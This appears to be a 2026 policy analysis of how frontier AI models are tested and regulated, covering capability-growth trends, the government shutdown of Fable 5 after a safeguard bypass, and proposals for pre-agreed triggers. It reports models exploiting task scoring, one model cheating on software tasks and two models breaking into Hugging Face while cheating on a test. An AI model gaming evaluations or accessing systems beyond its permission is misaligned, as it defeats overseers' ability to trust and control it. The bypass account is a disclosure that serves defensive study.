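If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 (2^(6/4)) in six months and 64 (2^(24/4)) in two years. If a model can complete four-hour tasks half the time, its successor two years later would have the same success rate on 256-hour tasks, each equal to more than six weeks of full-time human work. The table compares this with the older, slower trend.

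| Period | What takes about that long | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | The longest test window under the US order | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 5 months | Building Zero Energy | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | The interval between audits in the federal draft | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | California's review of its legal definitions | 8 times | 3.3 times |
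| 24 months | A typical wait for a new statute to be drafted, passed and applied | 64 times | 11 times |

Growth over two years depends heavily on the doubling time. At the two ends of METR's confidence interval, 158 and 104 days, it is about 25-fold and 130-fold. Legislators cannot plan for a particular figure in that range, but even the lowest would make a statute that named a benchmark and a pass mark out of date.

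The pace may also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company, and news reports put the effect at possibly a factor of two. METR says in the report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator would need that evidence to judge whether the doubling time was about to shorten.

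### What the doubling time leaves out

Task length does not measure danger. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Even within hacking, progress is uneven. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had perfect average scores on two kinds of short task but scored 52% on evasion, compared with its predecessor's 51%. The time horizon also does not account for safeguards, who can use the model, or how a group of agents would behave together.

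A 50% success rate can also mislead, because a model may always succeed at some tasks of a given length and always fail at others. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that needs reliable work would care about the failures, while an attacker who can choose the target would look for tasks at which the model always succeeds.

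The estimates are least reliable for the newest models. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with the task set it used until November. As of its January update, it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate, usually because the model had exploited the scoring.

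*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside statistical analysis, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator can therefore rely more on METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing than on its figure for any one model.

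The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons may have come from models moving through the range where difficulty hardly rises.

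Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more broadly that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work. He compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use by their own staff. The benchmarks implied that models could complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data suggested, and 41 times as long as Google's, at an 80% success rate. The comparison is rough, because Naam converts scores on a different index into task lengths, and staff sometimes give a model work that nobody could finish. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a shortfall when she tried six models on real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI. None met the standard it expects of employees.

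This gap gives regulators less extra time than it seems to. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if performance on real work improved as fast as performance on benchmarks, it would be about 20 months behind. Naam thinks it is also improving more slowly, since OpenAI's internal figure grew much less between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but more data of this kind would settle whether he is right, and developers could publish it.

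### Harder, newer and secret tests

Doubling also means that evaluators need tasks at several levels of difficulty rather than one very hard test. A test that will still challenge models in two years has to be about 64 times as demanding as what they can do now, and all models would score zero on it until they got close. If models can now do one-hour tasks, seven levels, with tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, would cover two years of progress.

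Timing experts on long tasks is expensive. To time three experts on each of twenty 64-hour tasks, an evaluator would pay for 3,840 hours of work, or $384,000 at $100 an hour. This helps explain why METR estimated the completion times for so many of its long tasks. But adding longer tasks improves the measurement. With the January task set, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Similarly, Irregular's longer scenarios still separated GPT-6 Astra from earlier OpenAI models when its short tasks barely did.

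Evaluators can also replace a test's questions. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The rebuilt test could distinguish between models again. The score may have been lower partly because the older flaws were in the model's training data and partly because the new ones are harder. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so evaluators who want to follow a trend also have to run older models on each new version.

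Secrecy helps less, because it can keep models from memorising a test but not from becoming capable enough to beat it. METR keeps its tasks private and uses only computing providers that retain no data, which stops the answers from leaking into training. But Zero Energy was new, so no model could have memorised it, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still beat it the first time the institute used it. The classified American benchmark will face the same difficulty, and because it is secret, outsiders cannot tell when it has saturated. Sharing a benchmark at least spreads the cost of rebuilding it. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a shared benchmark for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It will grade how much harm a jailbreak makes possible, not only whether one exists.

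Automation could in principle speed up testing as much as it speeds up model development, but so far it has failed at the most important part, which is designing new tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful. Software helps more with running tests. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop, which continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops where it is already precise. Ten more runs add little after 40 successes in 40 attempts, but they could change the conclusion after five successes in ten. The tool makes better use of a short testing window, but it doesn't help if the test is too easy.

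Monitoring after release does not require predicting how capable the next model will be. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help, and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it continues to monitor. This arrangement is only weeks old, and it works only while the developer runs the model. Anyone can run a model whose weights they can download. In 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in UK AISI's internal tests, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. The institute warns that this does not predict how soon they will match the more recent jump in hacking ability. If they catch up at a similar pace, monitoring one company's customers would delay wider access to that ability by less than a year.

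### Rules that name an outcome

A law could name the harm that a model must not be able to cause, and leave a regulator to choose the tests and replace them when they stop being useful. No statute reviewed here has fully tried this for frontier models, but OpenAI's safety framework works in much the same way. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

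The definition has outlasted several tests. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below "Critical", could not rule out "Critical" for GPT-6 Astra, and now rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical". The British institute built Zero Energy separately, but could still use the result as evidence and concluded that it supported OpenAI's rating. If the framework had named a score on ExploitBench, OpenAI would have had to rewrite the framework once models reached 100%.

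If the law set a score, a developer and a regulator could at least agree on whether a model had passed. An outcome leaves more room for argument, because somebody has to decide which simulated network is realistic enough to count, and decide again each time the testers build a new one. For example, the British institute treats Zero Energy as a hardened target. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and judged that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both findings may be correct, because the testers used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened".

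## Whether test results change what regulators and companies do

Most test results have had far less effect than one the US government acted on in June 2026. Amazon researchers had got past part of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. The Commerce Department took about a day to respond with an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off worldwide. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

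### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers related to hacking.

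According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

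The Amazon researchers found something narrower. By Anthropic's account, they asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. The model identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials asked him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

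Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to an Anthropic source, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

Anthropic did not do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world, including inside the United States. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both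 models for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

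### Who decided, and on what evidence

The Commerce Department issued the order, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI, the department's own testing centre, seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on what happened.

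Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, gave Congress a different account. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the rules did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations that month, so outsiders cannot check whether its results supported the order.

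Officials said they had wanted a fix rather than a ban. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites officials who called the controls a last resort after hours of talks. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access or started on a fix.

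The government's trust in Anthropic was already low. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to get Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it cut off a telecoms company's access when asked. But the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

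Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the bypass. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access with the company. If the government has good secret evidence of such an attack, the order would be much easier to defend.

Anthropic objected that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response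 seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask.

A government could still worry that a method that gets past a filter once might also work for something worse. Anthropic says it had set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, so that a minor bypass would let through only those requests. Testers could have investigated whether the Amazon method could go further, but no public account shows that anyone did so before the order.

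### What the improved filter blocked

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 passes it to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought highly even of the old safeguards, whose failure had led their department to act.

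The 99% figure applies to a single known method, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. The repair also made the model less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained that questions about basic biology were blocked.

The shutdown also took the model away from defenders. Mozilla had used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, which it then fixed, according to Scientific American. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable 5 when it went offline. If other models could reproduce the attack, the order cut off defenders while doing little to hinder attackers.

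The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but covered foreign nationals of every country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if somebody "releases" the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code.

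The department could reply that users can train a rival model on the answers. But export rules do not treat compiled software as released merely because a skilled engineer could reconstruct its source code. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to restrict the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before an American model's release. On 26 June OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies that the government had approved. The company had thought it might have to release the model in stages but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

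CAISI then ran more tests, with OpenAI's technical staff in Washington to answer questions, and the company announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source who said the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and pointed to the executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licences for releasing models. But ten days after that order, the Commerce Department had imposed a licence on Anthropic under a different law. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau could limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary route. Developers had also seen Fable 5 become unavailable, so they could hardly treat the next request as optional.

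| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Government stepped in** | Three days after release | Before release |
| **Main concern** | A bypass of the safeguards against hacking | Strong hacking ability |
| **Form** | Binding licence requirement | Request |
| **Access in the meantime** | Nobody for two weeks, then over 100 approved organisations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 approved companies |
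| **Time until public access** | 19 days | 13 days |
| **Published standard for ending the limits** | None | None |

The government handled GPT-5.6 better in one respect, because no customers depended on the model before the limits applied. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, had no published test to pass. In June an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. That is a capability threshold, but companies had no official way to measure whether a model had reached it.

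The review also concentrated on what customers might do with GPT-5.6. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR had caught Sol, the most capable version, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. In July, Sol was one of two models that broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Limits on customers could not have prevented the break-in, and public accounts do not suggest that METR's finding affected the terms of the launch.

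### The response to Mythos Preview

Two months before Fable 5, officials faced a similar problem with less warning. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. The company itself limited access to the model, first to 12 American technology and financial firms and then to about 40 more, in consultation with security agencies.

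The government had no plan for such a result, so it improvised its task force and its meeting with bank chiefs. Bessent led the response, largely because of the threat to the financial system. IFP says the cybersecurity agency CISA lacked access to the model for weeks, but The Decoder's *The White House weighs whether Anthropic's Mythos is too valuable* reported in April that CISA and intelligence agencies were already testing it. Perhaps only some staff had access, or had it for a limited time. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had barred its contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work because of a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

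In this case nobody doubted that the model was dangerous. But officials had not decided beforehand which agencies needed access, who would warn the banks, or what the companies running critical services should do first. A more accurate test would not have answered those questions. The executive order of 2 June was meant to produce a procedure for later models, but the procedure was not due until August, so the government improvised again with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

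### How often companies respond to outside findings

These cases attracted attention because somebody acted. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which four researchers published on 18 November 2026, examines what usually happens. They collected 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks.

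The team then looked for a company response to each of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. To count, a response had to be specific and in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to have documented it publicly and credited the finding. The team found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). It found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case of binding action.

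The 86% can include flaws that companies fixed, because a developer that repaired a flaw quietly, or announced the repair without saying who found the flaw, would count as not having responded. Companies have reasons to do this, since a detailed description of a fix can help attackers look for a way round it. Some findings were also only months old when the study appeared. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, there would still be 77 significant ones, or 43% of the total, with no adequate response.

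The definition can also make companies look better than they are, because a documented safeguard counts even if it does not work. Financial and drug regulators don't usually rely on a company's announcement that it has solved a problem. The researchers compared evaluators with oversight bodies in finance, drugs, food, energy and transport. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

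Developers do act on some test results. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and in the month before Fable 5's launch it doubled the number of staff working on cyber safeguards. Several companies added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, and OpenAI set tighter limits on hacking help from GPT-6.2 Astra. In most of these cases the developer acted on its own assessment, under its own policy, and could choose a response that still let it launch a product.

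The Amazon bypass is a rare case in which a company, Anthropic, publicly described a repair and credited the outsiders who had found the problem. By then, the government had taken its product off the market. Anthropic might have made the same repair anyway, but probably more slowly.

### Too little force or too little evidence

One explanation for the Belfer Center's figures is that the law attaches no consequences to most findings. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has to listen to CAISI. A developer that receives a bad result a week before launch can still launch on time. If this explanation is right, better tests would do little to change what companies do, and legislators should require companies to respond to the findings.

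The opposing worry is that consequences tied to immature tests would lead to arbitrary bans. Anthropic said that recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A simple calculation supports this. Suppose 200 independent teams examine a new model and each has a 2% chance of finding a narrow bypass. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

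A law that required withdrawal after any bypass would remove nearly every model, starting with the best-tested. It would also give developers a reason to keep outside testers away. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the June order could discourage companies from being open with the government.

Both sides of this debate can cite the Fable 5 case. The government had, or at least claimed, the legal force that supporters of binding consequences want, and the result was much what their opponents feared. But no law had tied the order to a test, so officials could choose the finding, the deadline, the penalty and the conditions for lifting it. They had also been in conflict with Anthropic for months. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. If the government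 and Anthropic had agreed on the conditions beforehand, observers could have compared the order with them.

The lack of a rule for what should follow a test result also helps explain why companies ignore some findings. Without such a rule, governments can also overreact. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a more predictable process after their models were restricted. So it is probably better to require a response to test results, but to reserve the most severe responses for findings that others have confirmed.

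### What a pre-agreed trigger would have to specify

A trigger is a rule, written before the test, that specifies which result leads to which action. The table compares what happened to Fable 5 with an example of such a rule. The time limits and percentages are invented.

| Question | Fable 5 in June 2026 | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Which findings count?** | A bypass, with no stated level of severity | A bypass that gives attackers a serious ability they cannot get from models already available |
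| **Who confirms it?** | Unclear | CAISI repeats the test and tries the same task on weaker models |
| **How quickly?** | 90 minutes for the company to comply | 72 hours to confirm, with a temporary block on the affected requests |
| **What follows?** | Shutdown of both models | Repair first, then limits on users, then withdrawal |
| **Who decides?** | Several officials, with conflicting accounts | One named official, who gives written reasons and whose decision a court can review |
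| **What ends the measure?** | Negotiation | The new filter stops 95% of an agreed set of attacks, including some the developer has not seen |

The severity of a bypass is the hardest entry to define. The shared scale that Anthropic and other companies are drafting uses four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
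- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic's June outline does not say how to combine the four criteria, and the method could decide the outcome. Suppose testers score each criterion from 0 to 3. A bypass that gives attackers no new ability, helps with one kind of attack, takes almost no work and is fairly easy to find might score 0, 1, 3 and 2. Adding the scores gives 6 out of 12, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying them gives zero. Multiplying makes more sense when the first score is zero, because a bypass that adds nothing to existing tools doesn't help an attacker, however easy it is to use.

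The rule would also need a fixed baseline, so that small increases in danger could not add up unnoticed. Testers could use a list of models from a set date and change it only after a public review.

A graded response lets regulators act on weak evidence without banning a model. Suppose a bypass could lead to attacks costing $1.98 billion, and blocking the affected requests would prevent them but cost users $20 million. Under the same comparison of costs used for holding back a whole model, the block is worthwhile once the probability of the attacks exceeds 1%. Withdrawing the model, at a cost of $495 million, would be worthwhile only above 20%. A regulator could therefore order the block on the first credible report and wait for confirmation before going further. In an emergency, such as an attack already under way on a power grid, it would need the power to go further without waiting, but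 the emergency order should lapse after a few days unless testers confirm the danger.

Findings that fall short of the trigger also need a procedure, because without one most of the findings in the Belfer Center study would still get no answer. A developer could have 30 days to say whether it had fixed the problem, planned to fix it, or rejected the finding, and why. The original tester could then repeat the test. Nobody would need to agree on how dangerous the model is, and a developer could send the details to a regulator in confidence if publishing them would help attackers.

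A trigger also needs a rule for when testers run out of time. If CAISI could not reproduce a bypass within 72 hours, the bypass might be harmless, or the centre might have had too few staff that week. If CAISI had to report which was true, the government could let the temporary block expire when the bypass was harmless and extend it once when the centre was short of staff.
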